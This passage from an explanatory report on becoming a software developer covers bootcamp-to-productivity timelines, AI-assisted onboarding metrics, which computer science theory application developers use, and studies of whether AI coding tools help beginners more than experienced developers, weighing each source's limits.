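| First accepted change | 1 week to 1 month after starting work | Ju and colleagues; *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* |
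| Output equal to colleagues' | 3 to 9 months after starting work | *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development*; Ju and colleagues |
| Command of a large project | 3 years or more | Zhou and Mockus, cited by Rodeghero and colleagues |

A full-time student who gets a developer job would therefore become fully productive 6 to 21 months after the first lesson. For example, a 14-week course, a three-month job search and six months of getting up to speed at work would take about a year.

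The job search is the weakest part of this estimate. Six months is a common cut-off for counting placements, but some people find work later or never. The Nairobi estimate comes from one class of 16, and the jobs its students found weren't necessarily in software. The ramp-up estimates come from studies of developers in general, so bootcamp graduates could need longer. LaunchCode's apprenticeships last 12 to 52 weeks, which is consistent with a ramp-up of three to nine months.

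Some employers add their own training stage. *Changing Software Engineers' Self-Efficacy with Bootcamps* (2021) describes a company that put about 450 future employees through bootcamps of 12 to 16 weeks before they joined its teams. It chose them from more than 12,000 applications and required basic programming skills. A beginner who took this route after an ordinary bootcamp would need another three or four months of training.

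### Onboarding with AI

AI tools could shorten several of these stages, since a new hire can ask them about unfamiliar code or a failed installation without interrupting anyone. Most of the evidence that this speeds up onboarding comes from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work. According to a post by Atlassian, DX's newer products track how much code AI writes and how effective agents are, so DX has a commercial interest in persuading companies that such measurements matter.

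DX measures ramp-up as the number of days until a new hire's tenth pull request is merged into the shared code. In September 2025, DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* reported that, at six multinational companies, new hires who used AI every day took 49 days, weekly users 73.5, monthly users 84 and non-users 91.

DX didn't assign AI tools at random, so daily users may have been more experienced or have joined teams with tidier code. Slow onboarding could also cause low AI use, since a new hire who spends the first month in training sessions has little reason to open a coding tool.

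The figures also mix learning with ordinary working pace. After onboarding, daily users merged 1.3 pull requests a week and non-users 0.65. At those rates, merging ten would take daily users about 54 days and non-users about 108, even with nothing to learn. The gap in onboarding time is therefore no bigger than the groups' ordinary difference in pace would produce.

Much of that gap in pace may reflect which developers use AI rather than the effect of AI itself. In *AI-assisted engineering* (2026), Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, reports that daily AI users merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week, 60% more than the 1.5 merged by non-users. But output rose only 10% to 15% when DX tracked it over more than a year of growing AI use.

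DX's later figures are lower still. Reock (2026), in *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, reports an average of 33 days for daily AI users across 400 companies, down from 39 a quarter earlier. The average had more than halved since early 2024, before AI use was widespread. The timing is consistent with AI shortening ramp-up time, but the mix of companies and new hires may also have changed. The 49-day figure came from only six companies, so the drop from 49 days to 33 isn't a trend.

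Companies can also cut this time without AI. Spotify's *How Backstage Made Our Developers More Effective* reports that new engineers once took more than 60 days to merge their tenth pull request, and that this fell to 20 days after the company introduced Backstage, an internal website for its software tools and documentation. Spotify has an interest in this result because it promotes Backstage to other companies, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Still, the drop is at least as large as the one DX links to AI.

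A controlled experiment in *Echoes of AI* (2025) gives better evidence that AI helps people start on unfamiliar code. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter among developers who used AI, and many participants said it made the unfamiliar technology easier to get into. But the experiment timed a single programming task, so the result may not hold over months of work inside a company.

### Ten pull requests and what a new hire has learned

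Even before AI, counting changes overstated new developers' progress. At Microsoft, new hires matched colleagues on check-ins in about half the time they took to match them on files changed. Developers can also reach a target sooner by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Spotify itself treats the time to a tenth pull request as a rough measure of how complex a company's software is. The Google researchers found their ramp-up measures so erratic for individuals that they advised using them only to compare groups.

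A new hire using a coding agent can merge a change while learning very little from it. On the dental clinics' website, an agent could do the first morning's reading and write the feature, and the pull request would count the same as one the new hire wrote alone. A curious new hire might learn more than they would have alone by asking the agent to explain every step, but a count of pull requests wouldn't measure that either.

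In a DX study of more than 20,000 developers, new hires who used AI daily made up to 55% more changes than longer-serving colleagues who used it less. The new hires almost certainly didn't know the systems better, so the number of changes must depend heavily on how people use the tools. Reock acknowledges that the time to a tenth pull request doesn't measure the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how well new hires understand the systems. At some companies in DX's data, the share of changes that cause failures rose by almost two percentage points, compared with a usual rate of about 4%, though quality improved at others.

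Gaps in a new hire's understanding may create work for experienced colleagues. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports interviews with 11 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. A senior manager said junior developers often optimised their code for the wrong things and that others had to spend time fixing it. Another interviewee wondered how thoroughly juniors who relied on AI were testing their work. These are two people's worries, and the interviews can't show whether AI made either problem worse.

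Access to an AI tool doesn't seem to give newcomers the understanding that experienced contributors already have. *LACY* (2026), a paper on guided tours of code for new hires, cites a study by Gu and colleagues in which experienced contributors using AI gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced ones. Newcomers may also get less out of the same tools, but this gap doesn't show that, because experienced contributors would presumably do better without AI too.

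## How much computer science theory do application developers use?

Application developers regularly use a small part of computer science theory. They need to know how to arrange data, how databases find records and what can go wrong when several operations run at once. In surveys, developers generally say that degrees include too much calculus and too little about testing and managing changes to code. Theory also matters in hiring, because employers test applicants on algorithms that many of them will seldom write at work.

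One argument for practical training is that many working developers never studied computer science at university. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) cites a 2015 survey of just over 20,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 48% had no university degree in computer science and 33% had never taken a university course in it. Some of them had presumably learned theory from books or at work, and the survey doesn't show how good they were. In the blog post *So that whole coding bootcamp thing is a scam, right?* (2016), Gayle Laakmann McDowell, who wrote a popular guide to coding interviews, argues that only about four courses in a computer science degree are critical, and that a bootcamp could cover them in three months because university students take four or five courses at once. McDowell thinks university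 graduates are still better, mainly because they have had four years for projects and internships.

The case for theory depends on problems that come up less often. *Priorities for the Education and Training of Software Engineers* (Lethbridge, 1999) lists reasons educators give for teaching subjects that developers rate as unimportant. Developers may not recognise how useful a subject is, or may later move into a field that requires knowledge they can't easily pick up at work. Studying a hard subject might also train the mind. *Towards Understanding Barriers and Mitigation Strategies of Software Engineers* analyses Reddit posts and reports that some people who became developers without the usual degree go back to study theory because they struggle to keep up with colleagues. One self-taught developer in its survey reported gaps in things computer science students learn early, such as common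 algorithms. These accounts don't show how common the problem is.

Much of the disagreement is about when developers should learn theory. A short course can leave most of it out as long as developers can recognize when they need it and learn it then.

### Triplebyte's interviews

In 2016, Triplebyte, a San Francisco company that interviewed programmers and matched them with startups, compared bootcamp graduates with computer science graduates. There were 100 people in the first group and about 150 in the second, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Can 'Coding Bootcamps' Fix The Shortage of Engineers?*

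The four-part interview took about two and a half hours. Interviewers, who didn't know the candidates' backgrounds, scored each part from 1 (a strong no) to 4 (a strong yes). Bootcamp graduates did at least as well as computer science graduates on practical programming and on designing web systems. They did worse on low-level systems, which includes how a computer manages memory, and much worse on algorithms. The practical questions weren't easy, since candidates had to understand a problem, work out a structure for the solution and write the code.

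However, Triplebyte interviewed only people who had passed its online programming test, and it didn't know how many from each group had failed. Suppose 100 people from each group took the test, and 60 computer science graduates passed but only 20 bootcamp graduates. The interviews would then compare the best fifth of the bootcamp graduates with the best three-fifths of the computer science graduates. Those interviewed from each group could look equally good at practical programming even if the typical bootcamp graduate was much weaker. The results therefore show that some bootcamp graduates can match computer science graduates on practical work, but not that most can.

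Triplebyte also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was a recruiting company and used the post to invite bootcamp graduates to apply. That interest is less likely to have biased the weak algorithm scores, because they made some of its candidates look worse.

The computer science graduates also did significantly better on algorithms than the average programmer Triplebyte interviewed, even though most of those programmers had at least two years of experience. Triplebyte takes this as evidence that most programmers don't use algorithm skills at work and gradually lose them. That is plausible, but some of the experienced programmers may never have studied algorithms, and Triplebyte didn't test the same people before and after a few years of work.

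Ammon Bartram, Triplebyte's co-founder, concluded that a company building databases or self-driving cars should probably hire people with computer science degrees, while most companies need programmers to solve practical problems on the web.

### What developers say they use

Lethbridge's 1998 survey is still useful because it covered so many subjects. In it, 181 software developers and managers rated 75 topics from 0 to 5 on how much they had learned about each in formal education, how much they knew about it at the time, and how useful and influential it had been.

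| Topic | Rank for importance | Learned in education | Known in 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific programming languages | 1 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Data structures | 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| User interfaces | 6 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Project management | 11 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Design of algorithms | 13 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Operating systems | 15 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Databases | 16 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Configuration and release management | 18 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
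| Differential equations | Below 25 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

Data structures, a standard part of theory courses, ranked second in importance, after programming languages. Most of the other topics had similar scores, so their ranks matter less than they seem to. For example, algorithm design scored 3.2, while operating systems and databases both scored 3.1.

The last two columns show how much people learned after leaving education. In education they had learned almost nothing about configuration management, which includes tracking versions of the code, but they learned a good deal about it at work. They also forgot much of their mathematics. Lethbridge suggests that courses for people changing careers could concentrate on the topics developers had to learn for themselves, which were nearly the same as the topics they rated most important.

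An earlier survey of 168 practitioners, which Lethbridge describes in *The Relevance of Software Education*, found that universities overemphasised compilers, programming language theory and the analysis of how long algorithms take, and paid too little attention to testing and configuration management. About 77% of respondents spent at least some of their time on real-time or embedded software, such as programs that control machines, so the survey may overstate how much web developers need to know about low-level systems.

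Surakka (2007), in *What Subjects and Skills are Important for Software Developers?*, got much higher ratings for theory by asking which subjects matter for demanding programming tasks. Eleven experienced Finnish developers rated data structures and algorithms 3.8 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.1 for Lethbridge's respondents on the same scale. They rated other areas of theory, such as automata (simple mathematical models of computing machines), 3.3, compared with 2.3. They still gave low ratings to physics and continuous mathematics, which includes calculus. Surakka suspects that developers on harder projects need to know several ways of storing and processing data, and to understand which are more efficient. The sample is tiny, and about a quarter of the respondents were researchers.

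In *The Industry Relevance of an IT Transition Programme* (2021), Tu, Tempero and colleagues contacted the 148 graduates of a 12-week course at the University of Auckland, New Zealand, for people with degrees in other subjects. They asked what the graduates had used at work, which is better evidence than asking what seems important. Of the 27 who completed the survey, 24 had used SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Nineteen had used recursion, in which a function calls itself, or had come across it in code. Twenty had written asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something such as a reply from a server.

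Asynchronous code involves concurrency, the handling of several tasks at once, which computer science students often study as part of operating systems. Concurrency can cause faults like the duplicate alerts on the dental clinics' website. If a patient presses the button twice, the server may start on the second request before it has recorded the first cancellation. For each request, it finds an active appointment, cancels it and sends an alert. A developer can fix this without knowing how an operating system works internally, but has to realise that two requests can overlap.

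The Auckland survey covered only topics the course taught or might add, so it can't show whether graduates needed the rest of a degree. People also tend to take jobs that fit what they know, so a graduate who has never studied compilers is unlikely to get a job writing them.

Whether developers write their own algorithms seems to depend on the product. In interviews for *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), four developers said their projects contained no hand-written algorithms, in some cases because the software only displayed or transformed data. Others had written algorithms ranging from simple sorting to Raft, a complicated method for keeping several computers in agreement. They often wrote their own because existing libraries couldn't handle their data or an unusual case.

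Tu and colleagues cite more recent studies that still find gaps between degrees and jobs, including in software design, quality, testing and configuration management. *The Gap between Higher Education and the Software Industry* (2023) describes earlier work in which the number of important subjects with large gaps rose to 11 when only reports from the previous five years were counted. But surveys like these probably miss some uses of theory, because developers can't report needing an idea they had never heard of.

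### A page that fails with a million records

Suppose the dental clinics' website has a page that shows managers every appointment with the patient's name. Appointments and patients are in separate lists. For each appointment, the code goes through the patients one by one until it finds the right one. This is a nested loop, because the loop through the patients runs inside the loop through the appointments.

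With 100 appointments and 100 patients, the code checks about 50 patients for each appointment, or 5,000 in total. The page loads instantly. The company then buys other clinics until it has a million appointments and a million patients. The code now checks about 500,000 patients for each appointment, or 500 billion in total. The number of records has grown 10,000-fold and the work 100-million-fold, because the work rises with the square of the number of records.

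An index avoids most of this work. In its simplest form, it is a list of patient numbers in order, each with the location of the full record. The code checks the middle number, rules out the half that can't contain the patient, and repeats. Finding a patient this way takes at most 7 checks in a list of 100 and at most 20 in a list of a million.

| Appointments and patients | Nested loop | Indexed lookup |
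| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 of each | 5,000 checks, far less than a second | 700 checks, far less than a second |
| 1,000,000 of each | 500 billion checks, about 83 minutes | 20 million checks, about 0.2 seconds |

The times are for a computer that makes 100 million checks a second. Real databases use more elaborate indexes and real speeds vary, but the difference in growth is the same. But a database has to build and store its indexes, and update them when records change.

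The fault is easy to miss because the feature's tests would pass if they used only a few records, and the inner loop might be a single call to a ready-made "find" function. The developer has to know that this call searches the whole list. To check for the fault, the developer can time the page with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 records of each kind. If the time roughly quadruples whenever the number of records doubles, a nested loop is a likely cause. The developer could then have the database match the two lists using an index, and have the page show 50 appointments at a time.

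Even with an index, the code would be slow if it sent the database a separate request for each appointment. At a thousandth of a second per request, a million requests would take about 17 minutes, most of it spent waiting. So the developer also needs to know that a request to another computer takes much longer than a check in memory.

None of this requires writing a proof or an index from scratch. General Assembly's course covers how running time grows with the size of the input, so a bootcamp graduate may already have learned the main idea. That idea also helps developers check code that an AI tool has written.

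Some requests need more theory. Suppose the clinics want the shortest route for a mobile dental van that visits 20 villages. A developer might write code that tries every order. This works well for 8 villages, which have 40,320 possible orders. Twenty villages have about 2.4 quintillion, which would take more than 770 years to check at 100 million a second. A developer who has studied algorithms would probably recognise this as the travelling salesman problem, know that a faster computer won't solve it, and use a library that finds good routes quickly. Someone who hasn't studied them might spend days trying to speed up the original code.

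### Skills that go out of date

Knowing React may give a new hire a faster start than knowing how a program's running time grows with its input, but only for as long as employers use React. The more general knowledge is useful in any programming language.

The skills required in computing jobs change unusually fast. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) compares American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. About 16% of the 2007 advertisements listed a skill that had disappeared or become much less common by 2019, such as Adobe Flash, which developers once used to make animated and interactive web pages.

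Deming and Noray's model treats a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. A worker's pay in year *t* is

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

where *w* is the pay rate in that career, *H* is what the worker learned in education, *a* is what they learn each year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose *H* is 10 and *a* is 1. After ten years, pay has risen by 63% if 2% of tasks change each year, but by only 8% if 6% do. The second worker has learned just as much, but more of it has become useless.

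The earnings data fit this prediction. Early in their careers, computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45% more than graduates in other subjects. By age 50, their pay had grown, but the advantage was down to 33%. These figures compare people of different ages in surveys from 2009 to 2017 rather than following the same people over time, so differences between generations may explain some of the change. Deming and Noray found a similar pattern in another national survey with data back to 1993.

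The advantage shrinks because of the jobs rather than the degrees. Graduates in other subjects who worked in computing or engineering began with an advantage of nearly 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade. The advantage grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other fields. A history graduate who becomes a developer after a bootcamp belongs to the first group, though many people in that group had never attended a bootcamp.

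Deming and Noray didn't test whether theory keeps its value while courses built around a framework lose theirs. They compared degree subjects and jobs, and they regard computer science degrees as career training that goes out of date. Still, teaching only one framework is clearly risky. Among the Auckland graduates, 20 had come across front-end frameworks. They were spread fairly evenly across Angular, Bootstrap, jQuery and React, and 11 had used more than one.

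Practical skills can last too. SQL dates from the 1970s, and nearly all of the Auckland graduates used it. A short course could therefore prepare people for change by teaching SQL, basic data structures and how to learn a second framework, without much of the theory taught in a degree.

A drop in demand for a specific skill may also do less harm than the model implies. Deming and Noray cite Horton and Tambe's study of Flash programmers after Apple announced it would stop supporting Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but the programmers' wages didn't suffer because they quickly learned other technologies.

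### Degrees and algorithm questions as filters

Employers may ask for a degree even when the job requires little of what it teaches, because they can't directly see how quickly an applicant will learn or how well they will cope with difficult work. A computer science degree is indirect evidence of both, since it shows that someone has passed several years of demanding courses. Economists call this kind of evidence a signal. The Nairobi employers who took success at university as evidence of ability were using the degree as a signal.

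Computer science graduates' higher pay doesn't seem to come only from general aptitude. Deming and Noray found that adjusting for scores on a widely used aptitude test barely changed the earnings advantage of computer science and engineering graduates. The remaining advantage could reflect what graduates learned, but also persistence or an interest in technology, which the test doesn't measure.

Algorithm questions in job interviews can be signals too. A commenter on the blog post *From the Boot Camp Trenches* defends them as partly an intelligence test and partly proof that the applicant is willing to study. The commenter also says that most applicants failed even a very simple programming exercise, and that it was much more accurate than choosing people by education. This is one employer's experience, but the exercise at least resembles the job.

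Interview questions may be closer to real work than their reputation suggests. In *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, Romaniuk (2026) rated 945 practice questions and found that 80.5% tested knowledge developers could use routinely or often, while only 7.7% were rarely relevant or mainly academic. However, there is no sign that a second person checked the ratings, and the questions came from public practice material, which may differ from what employers ask. Romaniuk also surveyed 911 volunteers, who rated the gap between recent interviews and real work at 3.14 on a scale from 1 to 5. Those answers are hard to trust because respondents rated four different kinds of gap, and every one of them gave all four the same rating within each period.

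An interview can test a relevant subject badly. A web developer needs to recognise when a page is searching a million records one by one, but an interviewer might ask them to write a search tree from memory while someone watches. Romaniuk cites experiments in which being watched raised programmers' stress and made them perform worse.

Even people with degrees have to prepare for these interviews. In *How do Software Engineering Candidates Prepare for Technical Interviews?* (2025), a survey of 131 candidates, 48.9% said their undergraduate courses hadn't helped them prepare. Most were negative or neutral about how well their courses had covered data structures and algorithms for interviews. *Towards Understanding Barriers and Mitigation Strategies of Software Engineers* included 46 people from non-traditional backgrounds. Of those who rated interview preparation, 88% considered it at least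 moderately relevant to changing careers. Candidates usually practise on sites such as LeetCode, which offers hundreds of short programming problems.

If Triplebyte's results are typical, an interview made up mostly of algorithm questions would favour new computer science graduates over many experienced programmers and over bootcamp graduates who are just as good at building web applications. An employer with far more applicants than jobs might accept this, because it can turn away many capable people and still fill every post.

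## Do AI coding tools help beginners more than experienced developers?

Early AI coding tools probably helped less experienced developers more, at least in how much code they produced. The evidence on coding agents is mixed. At one software company, junior and senior developers gained by similar percentages, but on the code-sharing site GitHub, the least active developers gained the most. No published study seems to show whether beginners who use agents also finish more useful software, which is what employers want from them.

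Part of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things. Suppose an agent lets the developer on the dental clinics' website build online cancellation in one day instead of three, which is a gain in task speed. If the developer spends the two spare days on other changes, the volume of code, as measured by pull requests and commits (saved sets of changes), rises too. But if the senior colleague who reviews everything is already busy, those changes will wait, and the team will release little more software. Even once released, online cancellation has little value if patients keep cancelling by phone.

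### The Copilot trials

Much of the early research was on GitHub Copilot when it was a code completion tool. In the experiment reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), developers with Copilot finished a set task 55.8% faster than those without it. Less experienced developers gained more, but so did people who spent more hours a day coding and those aged 25 to 44. The experiment measured only one task, so it doesn't show how much Copilot speeds up a developer's whole job.

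*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials at three companies in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers, and Accenture offered it to about three-fifths of 320 developers in Southeast Asia. A large electronics manufacturer gave it to all 3,054 developers in its trial in random order, so some teams had it six weeks before others.

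The researchers had usable data on 4,867 developers. They estimated that using Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true effect is plausibly between about 6% and 46%. The three trials gave different estimates (27%, 18% and 54%), and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. A large layoff cut short another trial at Accenture, and including its incomplete data lowers the average to 21%.

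Only the Microsoft data include developers' rank and time at the company. Pull requests rose by 40% among junior developers who used Copilot and by 7% among senior ones. They rose by 39% among developers who had been at the company for less time and by 13% among those who had been there longer. These gaps are large but imprecisely estimated. If Copilot helped both groups equally, chance alone would produce gaps this big about 13% of the time for rank and 21% of the time for time at the company.

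A simpler comparison gives stronger evidence that juniors benefit more. Over the first 29 weeks, being offered Copilot raised junior developers' pull requests by 13% and lowered senior developers' by 8%, counting everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted it. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large. Juniors were somewhat more likely to try Copilot, but that can't fully explain the gap, because seniors who ignored the offer should have shown no change rather than a fall.

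Copilot may have helped juniors more because it suggested code they would otherwise have had to look up. Senior developers already know many of those patterns and may find the suggestions distracting. Still, developers with shorter tenure accepted suggestions at almost the same rate as the rest (25.4% versus 24.3%).

Neither comparison cleanly separates beginners from veterans. More than half of the Microsoft developers counted as junior, and the cutoff for short tenure at the company was somewhere between two and four years. Someone with 15 years' experience elsewhere who had joined Microsoft the previous year would count as a newcomer.

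There is less evidence on code quality. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate for pull requests rose by about 10%. At Accenture, the share of builds that successfully compiled the code into a working program fell by about 17%. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and two of the study's six authors worked at Microsoft.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%, although the developers had expected it to speed them up.

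METR's result seemed to complement the Copilot finding. Someone who has maintained a project for years has knowledge of it that an AI tool lacks, so explaining the task and correcting the output can take longer than writing the code. But METR tested no beginners, so its trial can't show that they would have done better. It also timed individual tasks, while Cui and colleagues counted pull requests. A developer who takes longer on each task could still finish more in a week by working on two at once.

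In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, including agents (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no change, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

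METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, so its results probably underestimate how much time AI saves.

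METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made the problem worse. Developers also had trouble saying how long a task had taken, because they often did something else while an agent worked on it.

Some selection had already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%, though one person's account can't show by how much.

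*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to estimate how much the selection affected the second trial's results. It puts the overall speedup at about 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% for different mixes of tasks and developers. A calculation that deliberately favoured high speedups gave 20%. These estimates are for the tools of late 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since.

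### Who gained on GitHub by 2024

Data from GitHub suggest the opposite of what the Copilot trials found. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million commits made by about 160,000 developers to open-source Python projects between 2019 and 2024.

Developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced, but the beginners didn't seem to get more done. In a comparison of each American developer's output across quarters, going from no AI to the national average of 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits. Experienced developers' commits rose by 6.2%, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change.

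Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and notice mistakes in it, which is reasonable, but the study didn't test this. The study also didn't assign AI use at random, so something else, such as an exciting new project, might have led a developer to both use more AI and make more commits in the same quarter.

The estimates are also probably too low, because the program sometimes misidentifies who wrote a piece of code, and such random errors pull the estimated effect towards zero. A small real gain for early-career developers could easily have gone undetected. A statistically significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another also don't prove that the effect differs between them.

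### Coding agents and seniority

Two 2026 studies of coding agents break down their results in ways that relate to developers' experience. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers first used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and later mostly Claude Code, a coding agent.

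The company reached its goal in ten months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute part of this increase to AI. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Other methods, which averaged the effect over the whole period, gave estimates as low as 14%.

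Starting to use AI raised output by 27% among developers below senior level, 42% among senior developers and 39% among staff engineers, who rank above them. The differences between these groups were not statistically significant, so their gains may have been equal. Managers gained most, at 86%. He et al. think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more.

The amount of use made a larger difference. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output within nine months, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers may find more uses for AI, so this doesn't show that a light user would triple their output by using it more. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) reduced that problem by comparing each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers with themselves in different weeks. The engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in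 their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it, for the same amount of coding time. But people may save the work best suited to AI for the weeks when they use it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI coding tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many who appeared not to use AI in the same year could have been using it privately. Completion tools raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

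The increase depended heavily on how active a developer had been beforehand.

| Developers by earlier activity | Completion tools | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

Whether AI helped the least active developers more than the most active ones depends on whether we compare the percentage increase or the amount of extra work. With agents working alongside them, the least active developers made 217% more commits, but they started from about 0.4 a week, so the increase was less than one commit a week. The most active quarter made 62% more, starting from about 20.7, which is about 13 extra commits a week.

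An inactive developer isn't necessarily a beginner. The managers at the company that He and colleagues studied wrote little code because they had other duties, and they gained by a larger percentage than anyone else. Some of the least active people on GitHub are probably experienced developers whose jobs leave them little time for side projects.

Part of the increase may also come from timing, because people tend to try a tool when they are starting something new. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool that packages software to run on different computers, and found that their commits rose by 23%. Docker itself could have caused some of that rise. Even if all of it came from timing, it would explain only a small part of the gains from agents.

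The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grew over time. In He and colleagues' data, output rose with developers' cumulative use of AI, and AI users didn't pull further ahead of non-users after a new model's release. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among early Claude Code users rose sharply after a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, came out. Beginners could catch up by using agents more if practice matters most, whereas everyone's gains could grow without extra practice if better models matter most.

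### Knowledge, judgement and the age of the code

One explanation for the changing results is that completion tools supply knowledge, while using agents well takes judgement. A completion tool can show a beginner a standard piece of code that a senior developer already knows. An agent writes the whole feature, so the developer has to describe the work well and notice what is wrong with the result. A beginner who asks an agent to let patients cancel appointments online may not think to check that patients can cancel only their own. If this is right, beginners should gain more from completion tools and experienced developers more from agents.

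| Study | Main tools | Measure | Less experienced or active | More experienced or active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cui and colleagues, at Microsoft | Completion | Pull requests | +40% | +7% |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Completion and chat | Commits | No significant change | +6.2% |
| He and colleagues | AI code editor, then agents | Pull requests | +27% | +42% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Agents working alongside the developer | Commits | +217% | +62% |

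The Microsoft trial fits the idea that completion and chat tools help beginners more, but Daniotti and colleagues' results don't. Their data end in 2024, when most developers were still using those tools, yet experienced developers gained more than beginners.

The setting may explain this. At Microsoft, juniors had senior colleagues to catch their mistakes, and Copilot's suggestions were often short enough to check at a glance. Many early-career developers on GitHub work alone, and a chat tool can give them a long function that they can't judge. Beginners' gains may therefore depend on the people around them as well as on the tool, though nobody has tested this directly.

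The results for agents are also mixed. Estimates by He and colleagues suggest larger gains for senior developers, as the explanation predicts, but the difference could be chance. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the least active developers had larger percentage gains than the most active from every kind of tool. With agents that work alone, which should demand the most judgement, the least active group gained 105% and the most active 7%, the largest ratio of any tool. If inactivity is even a rough sign of inexperience, these results count against the explanation.

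The age of the code may matter as much as the developer's experience. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down. If a company gives its old systems to senior developers and its new ones to juniors, AI will seem to help juniors more even if both would gain equally on the same work.

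So the explanation remains plausible but unproven. Its best chance of being right concerns what happens after someone has written the code. A senior developer's judgement might show up as fewer faults, less rework or a better choice of what to build, and counts of commits and pull requests don't measure those things. (Whether beginners still learn enough to develop that judgement when AI writes their code is a separate question.)

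### From extra code to useful software

Demirer and colleagues estimated the combined effect of completion tools and both kinds of agents at several stages of the work, and found that the gains shrink as code gets closer to reaching users.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
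| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Lines of code are a particularly poor measure because agents often write longer code than a person would for the same job. A release is a version that the developer packages for others to use, so it is closer to a finished product.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which the stages that people still do limit what AI can add at other stages. In the simplest version, AI does one stage and people do the other. However much AI produces, and as long as people do no more than before, it can multiply the final output by at most

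(1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of the original cost that went on the stage AI now does, and σ measures how easily extra work at one stage can make up for a lack of it at the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means that it hardly can. If writing code was half the original cost, then *s* is 0.5 and the limit is about 1.26. Unlimited free code would raise final output by only 26%.

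The full model has several stages, and the limit would rise if a company hired more reviewers or let AI do some of the reviewing. The company in He and colleagues' study used AI reviews. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

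The company didn't undo changes more often than before, and fixes after merging also stayed level. That is encouraging, but these measures count only the faults that somebody notices and deals with. The extra code also came with higher spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

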